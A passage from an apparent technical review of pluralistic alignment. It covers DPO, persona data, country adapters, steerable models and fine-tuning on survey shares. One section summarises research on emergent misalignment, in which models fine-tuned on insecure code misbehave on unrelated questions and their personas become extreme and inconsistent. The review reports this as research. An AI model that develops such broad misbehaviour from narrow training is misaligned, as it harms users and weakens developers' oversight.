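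The same cautious scoring could work against pluralism. Many personas oppose "yes" and many oppose "no", so both answers would score poorly at the low end of their distributions, while a compromise that no persona ranks last would score well. A developer can use the distribution to find contested questions, but scoring by its low end would tend to suppress contested answers.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a set of reward models instead of one. They aim for pairwise calibration, which means that for every pair of answers, the share of reward models that score one answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The method needs no names or group labels, and they report better calibration in experiments.

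In the running example, 69 of 100 reward models would favour yes, and each would train its own student. If a service assigned users to students at random, 69% of users would get yes even if every student were completely one-sided. Sharpening is a problem when there is only one student, but not here, because the disagreement is between students.

Calibration on each pair doesn't determine which opinions go together. If 69% of the personas also say yes to a second question, calibration would be equally good whether the same reward models favour yes on both questions or largely different ones favour yes on each. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out more generally that pooled comparisons don't determine a distribution of reward functions, and it also requires groups to have influence in proportion to their size. Its method needs no group labels either.

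Labels remove much of this ambiguity. Group Preference Optimization learns from each group's feedback separately, according to Wu and Bodhwani. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* describes a separate method, group distributional preference optimization, which estimates how beliefs are distributed and conditions the model's answers on them. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe PAL, which places people in a shared preference space so that the model can adapt to a new person from a few examples. *MixDPO* (2026) stays closer to DPO but treats the strength of each preference as a variable with its own learned distribution. On three preference datasets, including PRISM and Community Alignment, it preserved subgroup preferences better while overall performance remained competitive.

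Persona data have an advantage over human feedback here because a teacher model can easily judge every pair as every persona, while human annotators rarely provide that much feedback. Shirali and colleagues showed that knowing which comparisons come from the same person improves DPO, and that feedback from every type of person on every pair makes it possible to learn the best single compromise policy. However, they also proved that with DPO-style losses, a method guaranteed to find that policy can use only the pairs on which all types agree. They conclude that using the disagreements requires training a separate reward model for each type.

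Wu and Bodhwani point out that no objective can recover an answer that nobody offered for comparison, or correct unrepresentative feedback or wrong group labels. Even a successful method may leave the developer with several reward models and no rule for choosing which one to use for a given user.

### An experiment on preserving disagreement

Developers can also remove disagreement before preference training begins, by combining several people's judgments into one label. If they took a majority vote in the running example, all 1,000 pairs would favour yes, the best-fitting reward gap would be infinite, and the student would always say yes, even with a coefficient of 1. If they kept only unanimous judgments, the question would disappear from the data.

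Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared such choices using real people's ratings. They recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each rated five replies to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–reply pairs. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the pairs. Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven open models with DPO on five versions of the toxicity ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the results. Lower figures are better:

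| How the training data treat disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep only the first rater's judgment | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. This favours training on individual judgments, but it isn't clear that the disagreement itself caused the difference. The full set has about three ratings per pair on average, so those models may simply have had more data to learn from. Averaging produces one label per pair and hides who disagreed, yet it worked about as well as keeping every rating. Unlike a majority vote, an average keeps some information about how strongly people felt.

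Ali and colleagues also compared DPO with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning method in which a "group" is a batch of sampled replies to one prompt, not a group of people. They trained both on the combined toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings. DPO lowered the toxicity score by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO lowered toxicity by 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. These results suggest that DPO learned more from a small set of ratings, but they don't show that either method preserves minority views better.

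None of these outcomes measures pluralism. A model can become less toxic while giving every user the same opinion. Ali and colleagues also generated the test replies at temperature 0, which would hide any spread of answers the models had learned. Most relevant here, they trained separate models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. DPO can therefore transmit differences between groups when each group has its own model, although these differences were small and concerned the tone of the replies more than the positions they took.

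## Whether trained models give different views on request

When Ali and colleagues trained separate models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, the models differed slightly in tone. Steerable pluralism requires a model's positions to change with the group, not just its tone. A developer can train a separate model for each group, or train one model on everyone's answers and name the group in the prompt.

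### One adapter per country

Agarwal and colleagues tested separate models with PLURAL, a dataset they built from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. The released dataset uses 100 people from each of 20 countries, matched to the country's mix of sex, age and education. Of the survey's 59 groups of questions, the researchers kept the 41 about how people ought to behave, such as whether to put family before leisure. They dropped questions about facts and habits, such as whether elections are fair or how often someone attends religious services, because the answers don't tell a model what to recommend.

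For each person and question group, a teacher model received the person's profile and answers and wrote five everyday dilemmas. For each dilemma, it also wrote a short reply that fitted the person's answers and another that took a contrasting position. A second prompt expanded the short replies into full answers that kept the same positions. The pipeline chose the teacher at random from GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2, so that no single model's tendencies would dominate. Agarwal and colleagues report roughly 500,000 preference pairs, although 2,000 people × 41 question groups × 5 dilemmas comes to 410,000.

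Real people supplied the opinions, so the teacher only had to express them. Earlier checks had shown that most of the differences between countries, and nearly all the variety within them, survived the conversion. The researchers also read 50 random pairs and judged that 98% agreed with the person's survey answers. The errors they noticed were mostly in the setting, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where marijuana is illegal. People with similar profiles did not all get the same dilemma. Of 150,070 pairs of questions written for such people, only 3.3% had a similarity score above 0.75.

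Agarwal and colleagues then trained five adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one each for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. They trained each adapter with DPO on about 18,000 pairs from its country, with the coefficient β set to 0.1 and a single pass through the data.

The test used dilemmas based on GLOBE, the separate study of managers' values. GLOBE rates each society on nine dimensions, such as how much it rewards achievement and how much it accepts inequality of power. Each adapter answered 100 dilemmas per dimension, and GPT-5 Mini scored every answer from 1 to 7. The error is the average absolute difference between the adapter's nine average scores and the country's.

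Training reduced error in all five countries, from 15.7% in Japan to 27.7% in India. Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced error by only 1.4% to 6.3%. Giving it the country's nine GLOBE scores often didn't help, even though those scores are the test's correct answers. A model this small may be unable to turn a score such as 4.2 for assertiveness into advice about a promotion.

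Training improved the match on most dimensions but worsened it on humane orientation and hardly changed it on gender egalitarianism. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that safety training limits change on gender egalitarianism, since matching some countries more closely could mean endorsing unequal rights to work. PLURAL contains such positions because the pipeline reproduces what respondents said.

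### Survey answers compared with invented personas

Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the survey was necessary. They ran about 1,300 PersonaHub personas whose descriptions contain the string "india" through the same two-stage pipeline with the same teachers, but this time the teachers had to invent the opinions. They then trained one adapter on 5,000 of the resulting pairs and another on 5,000 PLURAL pairs from India.

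| Training data for the Indian adapter | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
| 5,000 PersonaHub pairs | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| 5,000 PLURAL pairs | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| All PLURAL pairs from India | 0.943 | −27.7% |

With the same amount of data, survey answers reduced the error about two and a half times as much as invented opinions did. This is the study's most direct evidence that a persona's opinions should come from real people. But the two datasets probably differ in other ways. The PLURAL dilemmas cover 41 groups of questions about values, while a persona such as an Indian software engineer may lead the teacher model to write about work. Some of the personas may also be Americans, because the string "india" occurs in "Indiana". The comparison covers only one country.

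### How much of the gain is specific to the country

The reductions in error look less impressive when compared with the differences between real countries. The GLOBE profiles of the five countries are on average 0.494 points apart. After training on all its data, the Indian adapter was 0.943 points from India's profile, almost twice that average.

The adapters were also very close to each other, with an average distance of 0.089. If the Japanese adapter is that far from the Indian one, its error against India's profile is at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032, about 21% below the untrained model's error, even though its training data included no Indian respondents. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from a change that all five adapters share. They may have become more willing to take a side, because the teachers were instructed to do so and to avoid sounding neutral. The survey data's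 advantage over PersonaHub may also be partly not specific to any country, since those two adapters' errors differ by 0.144, more than the typical distance between adapters for different countries.

Scoring every adapter against every country would show how much of the gain is specific to the target country. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the test on two Qwen models, they chose Brazil partly because its profile is far from the global average, so a model could not improve just by moving towards that average. Error fell by 6.7% and 6.0%, less than with any Llama adapter, though they had not adjusted the training settings for the Qwen models.

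The adapters kept 18% of the real spread between countries (the ratio of the two average distances, 0.089/0.494). When the researchers replaced DPO with SFT on the preferred answers, the share rose to 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two. The data therefore contain more of the difference between countries than DPO extracted. But these figures measure only how far apart the models are, not whether the SFT models were also closer to their own countries.

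All three figures show compression, whereas DPO with a coefficient of 0.1 would eventually produce caricature in the running example. These results are compatible because groups A and B lean in opposite directions on assisted dying, while most countries probably lean the same way on most dilemmas. Suppose 80% of people in one country and 60% in another favour an option. If the starting model has no preference, DPO's optimum with the same coefficient puts both models above 98%, and the 20-point gap shrinks to less than 2 points.

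The test may also have understated the spread because it used greedy decoding. Even if SFT had taught both of these models the 80% and 60% exactly, greedy decoding would make them choose the majority's option every time. Sampling many replies to each dilemma instead of one might have shown more than 30% of the spread for the SFT models. It would also have shown whether an adapter reproduces disagreement within its country.

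Agarwal and colleagues showed 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan pairs of replies and asked which was more typical of values commonly held in their country. Evaluators chose the PLURAL adapter's reply over the untrained model's 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result was not significantly different from chance. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, a dataset of real people's preferences, the adapter won 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil, and its overall rate of 57% was not significant.

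For each comparison, the researchers selected the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most. This makes differences easier to see, but it probably also raises the percentages above what they would be on ordinary questions. The evaluators in India and Brazil were mostly men, and more than half were under 30, although the question was about their country's values, not their own. They never saw a reply from another country's adapter, so an Indian evaluator might also have found the Japanese adapter more typical of India than the untrained model.

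### One model that answers for a stated value or group

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, trained single models to answer for whichever value or group was named in the prompt. One dataset, Value Kaleidoscope, pairs a situation, such as stealing food to feed orphans, with a value, such as the right to life. The model must decide whether the value supports the act, opposes it or does neither. The other, OpinionQA, consists of American survey questions, and the model must pick the most common answer in a named group, such as liberals.

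The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in several ways. The simplest was SFT on the correct answers alone. In another version, the model learned to write an explanation before its answer. Some of the explanations came with Value Kaleidoscope, and GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the others. When GPT-4.1 Mini chose the wrong answer, the researchers gave it the right one and asked it to explain why it was right. The last method was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own reasoning and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

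| Method | Value Kaleidoscope, Llama | Value Kaleidoscope, Qwen | OpinionQA, Llama | OpinionQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no fine-tuning | 62.4 | 65.5 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| SFT on answers alone | 77.1 | 78.8 | 67.7 | 69.4 |
| SFT with GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations | 76.9 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| SFT with the dataset's explanations | 78.7 | 79.4 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 81.3 | 72.3 | 70.2 |

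Every kind of fine-tuning made the models much better at answering for a stated value or group. With reinforcement learning, both small models also beat GPT-4.1, which had no such training and scored 76.5% and 66.3% on the two datasets. Reinforcement learning also needed less data, matching the other methods on Llama with 10% to 20% of the training examples for Value Kaleidoscope and 25% to 30% for OpinionQA.

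Students trained on synthetic explanations scored 0.2 to 3.3 points lower on accuracy than students trained on answers alone. However, they did better in three of the four cases on a measure that gives each answer category equal weight, so the explanations may have helped with rare answers at the expense of common ones. The explanations that GPT-4.1 Mini wrote after the fact may partly account for the lower accuracy, since they support an answer that the teacher would not have chosen.

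These scores show that one model can learn to use the label in its prompt, but not that it represents the group well. OpinionQA counts the group's most common answer as correct. In the running example, a student that always said yes as group A and never as group B would therefore score 100%, despite caricaturing both groups. A student that reproduced each group's true shares would lose marks whenever it gave a minority view. The test questions also came from the same two datasets as the training questions, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs labelled examples from the domain where it will be used.

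The models trained by reinforcement learning were rewarded for giving one side, but their reasoning was more balanced than their answers. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the situation and the Llama model's reasoning, hid the named value or group, and asked for the answer that the reasoning supported. Claude's answer matched that of the model trained by reinforcement learning 77% of the time on Value Kaleidoscope and 70% on OpinionQA, compared with 90% and 95% for the model trained on synthetic explanations. In all 20 mismatches that the researchers read, the reasoning covered more than one point of view before reaching an answer.

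### Learning whom to answer for from examples

Users rarely describe themselves to an assistant, so a model that depends on a persona in its prompt may have little information about them. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization), trained one model to infer a user's preferences from several pairs of answers that the user has already judged. The prompt contains these pairs, followed by a new question, and the model learns to give the answer that this user would prefer, using a preference objective similar to DPO's. The largest experiment used a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and 1,500 synthetic personas built from age, location and gender.

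To get varied answers, Singh and colleagues first asked a model for several viewpoints on each question and then had it answer from each viewpoint separately. Also using several models cut the average similarity between answers from 0.94 to 0.71. To make the personas more consistent, they had GPT-4o pick an answer at random when a description didn't settle which one the persona would prefer. GPT-4o then added a detail to the persona that would lead to the same choice next time.

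That step reduced the average entropy of a persona's choice from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, which is like going from a 66:34 split to about 97:3. Consistent personas are easier to learn from because the examples in the prompt predict the next choice, but real people are less predictable. The method deliberately creates something close to the over-determination that Suchecki and Florès found in models' survey answers. It is therefore better suited to a model that serves individuals than to one that should reproduce disagreement among similar people.

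On new synthetic users and new questions, a language model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 82.6% of the time. This rose to 90.3% when the trained model wrote a description of the user before answering. The untrained model reached 90.9% when given the true persona. Training therefore taught the model to infer a user description it had not been given, and the result was about as good as ordinary persona prompting.

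The researchers then tested the model with 50 real people. Each participant first judged some pairs of answers, and these judged pairs became the examples in the prompt. Participants later chose between the model's answer and a baseline's without knowing which was which. Across 11 questions, they preferred the answers of the model trained on synthetic personas to the untrained model's 68.2% of the time and to an SFT model's 72.3% of the time.

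It's less clear that participants preferred the model because it had adapted to them. On the synthetic users, a model trained with the same kind of preference objective, but apparently without the examples in its prompt, also beat the untrained model 72.4% of the time. Better responses in general might therefore explain much of the result with real people. Prompting the model with another participant's examples would have been a useful control, because only a model that adapts to the individual should do worse with the wrong person's examples.

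Singh and colleagues also left out personalization based on values and focused on topics such as travel, to avoid reinforcing political or moral biases. They report a benefit on PRISM too, where real participants discussed values. But their main human study is about recommendations, and a model that can infer from a few choices that someone prefers hiking to museums may not be able to infer their view on assisted dying.

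### Joint or separate training

Agarwal and colleagues trained only a set of adapters, so they leave open whether one model that is given the country in its prompt would work better. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan compare a single model with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method in which a main model consults a pool of smaller models that represent different communities and chooses the one that best reflects the requested value. On Value Kaleidoscope, with Llama 3 8B, Modular Pluralism scored 63.3% and the single model scored 77.1% after SFT. The comparison is uneven because the SFT model had many labelled examples from the dataset and Modular Pluralism needs none.

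Both designs have compressed the differences between cultures. The jointly trained models in *Aligned but Flattened* kept less than a third of the human differences, and PLURAL's separate adapters kept 18% to 30%. The two studies used different measures, so these figures can't show which design keeps more, but separate training evidently isn't enough to prevent compression.

Each design probably has some advantages. An adapter can't ignore the country, because all its training data come from there, whereas a joint model can ignore the label and may lose little by doing so in long replies. But a joint model can learn what the countries have in common and answer for people who have no adapter. Singh and colleagues' model achieved its 82.6% on personas not seen in training, while an Indian adapter offers no obvious way to ask for the view of a retired woman in Kerala or of anyone in Nepal.

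PLURAL's released data would allow a direct test of whether a model gives different views on request. A developer could train a separate adapter on each of five countries' pairs, and a joint adapter on all the pairs with the country named in each prompt. A second joint adapter, trained on the same pairs without the country names, would show how much the names contribute. Scoring every adapter against all five countries would separate the gain specific to one country from the gain that comes from training on any country's pairs.

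### Personas as a population

A model can follow each persona's instructions and still produce a population very unlike a human one. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested this with 1,144 personas described by 26 attributes, including age, country, politics and a low, neutral or high level of each of five personality traits. Eight models each took a 44-question personality test as every persona. The researchers treated each set of answers as a point in a 44-dimensional space and compared these points with those of 2,058 Americans who had taken the same test.

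They used three measures. Coverage is the share of real people who have at least one simulated persona nearby. "Nearby" means no further away than the person's k-th nearest human neighbour, for a fixed k:

Coverage = (number of real people with a persona inside that radius) / (number of real people)

Uniformity shows whether the personas are spread out or sit in clumps. The researchers use the Hopkins statistic:

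H = Σu / (Σu + Σw)

Here u is the distance from a randomly placed point to the nearest persona, and w is the distance from a randomly chosen persona to its nearest neighbour. For randomly scattered personas the two distances are similar and H is about 0.5. If the personas form tight clumps, w is small and H approaches 1. The real people scored 0.57.

Complexity estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in. If points lie along a line, doubling the radius around one of them takes in about twice as many neighbours. On a flat surface, it takes in four times as many. The estimate works backwards from the distances r₁ to r_k between a point and its k nearest neighbours:

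Dimension = −1 / (average of log(r_ℓ / r_k) for ℓ = 1 to k − 1)

The real people scored 14.4. No single measure is enough. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, had excellent-looking scores of 22.3 on complexity and 0.50 on uniformity, but its coverage was only 0.06 because its personas gave varied answers that hardly anyone gives.

Two pairs of models show the effect of SFT on persona data. CoSER-Llama-8B is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on literary characters. CoSER-Qwen-32B is a persona-trained version of Qwen3-32B that the researchers built to approximate the supervised stage of a third model, HER-32B, which also went through reinforcement learning. The table also gives the effective number of answer options, 1/Σp², where p is the share of personas choosing each option. It is 1 if all personas give the same answer and 5 if they use all five options equally.

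| Model | Coverage | Complexity | Uniformity (H) | Effective options, personality | Effective options, moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 14.4 | 0.57 | 3.69 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.69 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| After persona SFT (CoSER-Llama-8B) | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 1.36 | 4.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.70 | 3.23 | 1.83 |
| After persona SFT (CoSER-Qwen-32B) | 0.56 | 4.6 | 0.72 | 2.35 | 1.95 |
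| After reinforcement learning (HER-32B) | 0.38 | 6.8 | 0.65 | 3.58 | 3.21 |

On the personality test, persona fine-tuning narrowed both populations. The effect was largest for the Llama model, which then gave the middle answer, 3, to 83.7% of questions and otherwise used only 1 and 5. This resembles blending because everyone becomes neutral, but it may also mean that training on fiction damaged the model's ability to fill in a questionnaire. Reinforcement learning made the Qwen personas more varied but moved them further from real people, and coverage fell again, from 0.56 to 0.38. The effect of reinforcement learning is less certain than that of supervised fine-tuning, because HER-32B's supervised stage may have differed from the researchers' approximation of it.

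The reference population is also American, while the personas come from several countries, so a model could lose coverage by playing a Nigerian persona well. Xiao and colleagues argue that their estimates are conservative because a worldwide reference would be even harder to cover. Either way, a change between two versions of the same model is better evidence than any single score, because both versions answered as the same personas.

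### High fidelity and caricature

Xiao and colleagues measured fidelity as the rank correlation between each persona's assigned trait level and its test score. They also calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of the "high" and "low" personas divided by the standard deviation within those groups. Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a d above 6. Qwen3-32B had the highest values of both, with a fidelity of 0.94 and a d of 13.7. The gap between its extraverts and introverts was too large, and the variation within each group too small, to resemble any real population.

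Xiao and colleagues compare these values with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between real groups. That comparison is too harsh because these personas were defined by the trait being compared, and real groups usually are not. If researchers divide people into thirds by their scores on a normally distributed trait, the top and bottom thirds differ by a d of about 4. The d of 13.7 is more than three times that, so the conclusion about Qwen3-32B holds. The original Llama model's d of 7.8 is about twice as large as it should be, so the model exaggerates group differences less than the researchers' comparison suggests.

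Persona SFT reduced the exaggeration in both pairs, from 7.8 to 4.1 for Llama and from 13.7 to 9.6 for Qwen. For Llama, fidelity also fell, from 0.92 to 0.80. The fine-tuned Llama's gap between groups (d) is close to the human value, but its coverage of 0.16 shows that its population is the more distorted of the two, so checking only the gap would be misleading.

### The same models on moral dilemmas

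On 131 moral dilemmas, the Llama model's number of effective options rose from 2.99 to 4.27 out of a possible 5 after fine-tuning, the widest range of any model in the study. The Qwen series rose from 1.83 to 1.95 after SFT and to 3.21 after reinforcement learning. At first sight, persona training seems to have widened the range of moral opinion while narrowing personality.

The wider range may be mostly noise, because a model that picked answers at random would use all five options equally. If the variety came from differences between the personas, their attributes should help predict the answers, yet political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model. Even that may be chance, because with 1,144 personas in four ideological categories, an attribute with no effect would be expected to explain about 3/1,143, or 0.26%. Ideology explained 0.3% for the fine-tuned Llama model.

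The study had no human answers to these dilemmas, so it can't show how much ideology should have mattered. The models judged whether the narrator or the other people in a situation were in the wrong, and politics may have little to do with that. The prompt also described the model as an impartial observer, right after instructing it to answer as the persona, which may have weakened the persona's influence. A better test would use questions on which real groups are known to disagree, and ask each persona more than once to separate disagreement between personas from randomness.

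The training data also limit the conclusions. Literary characters have vivid personalities and distinctive ways of speaking, but the data do not record what share of any group holds a given view on assisted dying. Fine-tuning on them is closer to teaching a model to play characters than to training it on the labelled survey data in PLURAL. The results show that persona training can narrow a population, and that the same model can look narrow on one task and varied on another. They don't show what a student model would learn from a million opinions with the persona attached.

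### Whether later training weakens the personas

A student that has learned to answer as different people may later be fine-tuned for an unrelated purpose. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) tested how such training affects a model's personas. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, begins to behave badly on unrelated questions. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models on insecure code, and fine-tuned the same models on secure code as a control.

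Every version then answered a 30-question moral questionnaire as each of 100 PersonaHub personas, answering each question ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. To measure how much the personas differed, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the personas' average answers to each question, then averaged it over the questions. They measured consistency by how little a persona's answer to the same question varied across the ten repeats.

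Training on insecure code moved the personas' average answers 70% further apart and made their answers more extreme. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. Consistency fell by 75% on average, so a persona's repeated answers varied roughly four times as much as before. A personality questionnaire gave similar results for GPT-4o. None of the four models showed a statistically detectable drop on a general knowledge test.

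Fine-tuning itself caused part of the damage. The models trained on secure code lost 60% of their consistency, and GPT-4o's share of extreme answers rose to 48%. But when these models' answers varied, they mostly shifted by one point on the scale, whereas the models trained on insecure code more often shifted by two or more. With other datasets and gentler training settings, training on harmful medical, financial and sports advice moved the personas of two Qwen models 4% to 16% further apart, while training on good medical advice moved them 2% and 13% closer together. Some of these changes are too small to distinguish from noise.

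Costa and Vicente also looked for the change inside one of the Qwen models. They recorded its activations for 1,000 persona prompts and calculated the participation ratio, the measure of independent directions that Suchecki and Florès used for survey answers. At the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, and this fall was about 7 percentage points larger than the one after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions was only about half a point. The researchers trained each version once, so a second run might give a different figure.

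The harmful and harmless training data both changed how the models answered as personas, although neither dataset contained any. A developer who adds a narrow fine-tuning stage after persona training therefore has reason to test the personas again, even when the new data are harmless. The test should ask each persona the same question more than once, because the gap between groups can grow while each persona becomes less reliable.

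## Whether trained models match the distribution of views in a population

A student model that gives each group's view on request may still give the same answer every time when the prompt doesn't specify whose view to give. The natural baseline for these default answers is the same model before post-training, because pre-training pushes a model to reproduce views about as often as people write them down.

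### Pre-trained models and their aligned versions

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues made this comparison in the 2024 paper that defined the three kinds of pluralism. They suspected that standard alignment methods make models less representative of internet users, whose writing makes up much of the pre-training data. They gave pre-trained and post-trained models from the LLaMA, Gemma and GPT-3 families questions from international opinion surveys and a 120-item personality test. They compared the models' answer shares on the surveys with those of people in the United States, Japan and Germany, and on the personality test with those of a worldwide sample. The figures below are Jensen–Shannon distances (the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence), so lower values mean a closer match.

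| Model | US opinions, pre-trained | US opinions, post-trained | Personality, pre-trained | Personality, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Tulu version) | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The post-trained version matched people less closely than the base version in 23 of 24 comparisons across models and tests. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality test. The researchers advise caution about that pair because OpenAI had replaced the original models, and the researchers couldn't confirm that one replacement was the base version of the other.

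These models date from 2024 or earlier, but *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in the newer Gemma 3. On questions from the same opinion surveys, its divergence rose from 0.094 before post-training to 0.270 after. The square root of 0.270 is 0.52, so Gemma 3's error after post-training is about as large as Gemma 7B's.

### Dilemmas that divide people

An average distance hides which questions models match poorly. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) separates questions on which people agree from questions on which they don't. The researchers collected posts from a Reddit forum where users describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each post as a neutral dilemma, and the researchers kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised as coming from the forum, so that models couldn't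 recall the thread. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts of acceptable or unacceptable, about 32 per dilemma.

Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The error is the absolute difference between the human and model shares of "acceptable", which for two options equals the total variation distance. At a temperature of 1, three OpenAI models had errors of 0.23 to 0.25 and the other seven had errors of 0.29 to 0.34. The error was 0.29 when the model was told to answer as a Reddit user of a randomly drawn age and gender, and 0.27 when the personas used each commenter's age, gender and politics, inferred from where they had posted. Neither kind of persona did better than the best models given the plain question.

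The models matched people closely on dilemmas where over 90% of commenters agreed. On dilemmas where commenters split between 50:50 and 60:40, the error of the OpenAI models rose to about 0.34, and the models often gave the same verdict, usually "acceptable", nearly every time. Predicting a 50:50 split on each of those dilemmas would give an error of at most 0.1.

The larger gap on contested dilemmas doesn't necessarily mean that models understand them less well. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would be off by 0.05 where 95% of people agree and by 0.45 where 55% do. One-sided answers can therefore produce a gap that widens with disagreement, even in a model that identifies the majority view perfectly. The measured gap of 0.34 is smaller than 0.45, so the models weren't completely one-sided.

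Russo and colleagues found that the models' reasons were also less varied than people's. They used a classifier to identify the values in each explanation and grouped them into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the top ten values were the same in both lists, but the models mentioned values outside their top ten much less often than people did.

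The reference population is the forum's commenters, a self-selected group who can read each other's verdicts before posting. The models are from 2025 or earlier. Still, the errors on divided dilemmas, averaged over more than 300 dilemmas, are far larger than sampling noise from 32 verdicts per dilemma could explain.

### Training on survey shares

The obvious remedy is to train on the spread itself. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, built a dataset called SubPOP from American opinion surveys. Its training part has 3,229 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, with the answer shares of 22 groups defined by traits such as education, politics or region. Each training prompt names a group and asks a question. The target is the group's whole set of shares:

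L(θ) = average over questions q and groups g of KL(p_human(· | q, g) ‖ p_model(· | q, g))

This loss has the same optimum as supervised fine-tuning on individual answers, but the shares come straight from the survey, so the developer doesn't have to sample or repeat examples. The order of the two distributions in the loss matters. If 90% of group A says yes, a student that says yes 99% of the time has a loss of 0.144, and a student that says yes 81% of the time has a loss of 0.031. Both are off by nine points, but the loss is nearly five times as large for the student that almost never gives the minority answer.

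Suh and colleagues fine-tuned four pre-trained models and tested them on surveys left out of training. One test used about 500 Pew questions from other survey waves, which covered some new topics. The other used 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers, with the best prompting method for each model.

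| | Pew, Llama-2-7B | Pew, Llama-3-70B | General Social Survey, Llama-2-7B | General Social Survey, Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over the options | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Best prompting | 0.173 | 0.138 | 0.206 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 0.106 | 0.094 | 0.121 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Prompting a small pre-trained model to answer as a group was barely better than guessing that every option is equally popular. Fine-tuning cut the distance by 32% to 40% on the Pew questions, based on the averages in the paper's results (its abstract gives "up to 46%"). The last row is the distance between one sample of people and another, so it is about the best score possible. For Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning closed roughly half of the gap between prompting and that limit.

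The gain extended to groups that were missing from the training data. SubPOP has no age groups, but the trained model closed about 45% of the gap for them on average, compared with 47% for the groups it had trained on. This suggests that such training could help predict the views of groups nobody has surveyed. But the model would also improve this evenly if it had mainly learned how Americans in general answer Pew questions. Da Silva and colleagues found that a baseline that ignored groups was hard to beat.

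Suh and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned model uses the group label by comparing its answers as one education group with the real answers of every other education group. Among people, the distance between two groups' answers grows as their levels of education get further apart. The fine-tuned model showed a similar pattern, although four of the six education groups were new to it, while the original model showed none. The fine-tuned model therefore did use the label, but the comparison doesn't show how large its differences between groups are, so they could still be smaller than the human ones.

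More training data helped, but with diminishing returns. Training on a random quarter of SubPOP produced 72% to 78% of the improvement from training on all of it. Extrapolating this trend, Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reduce its distance from 0.096 to 0.07.

Every SubPOP prompt names a group, so the study doesn't show how the trained model answers when no group is named. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) used prompts containing only the question and the lettered options. Jo took 1,506 Pew questions, with the overall share of Americans who chose each answer, and fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B, a very small instruction-tuned model, on 70% of them. The mean Wasserstein distance between the model's answer distributions and people's was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on the test questions afterwards.

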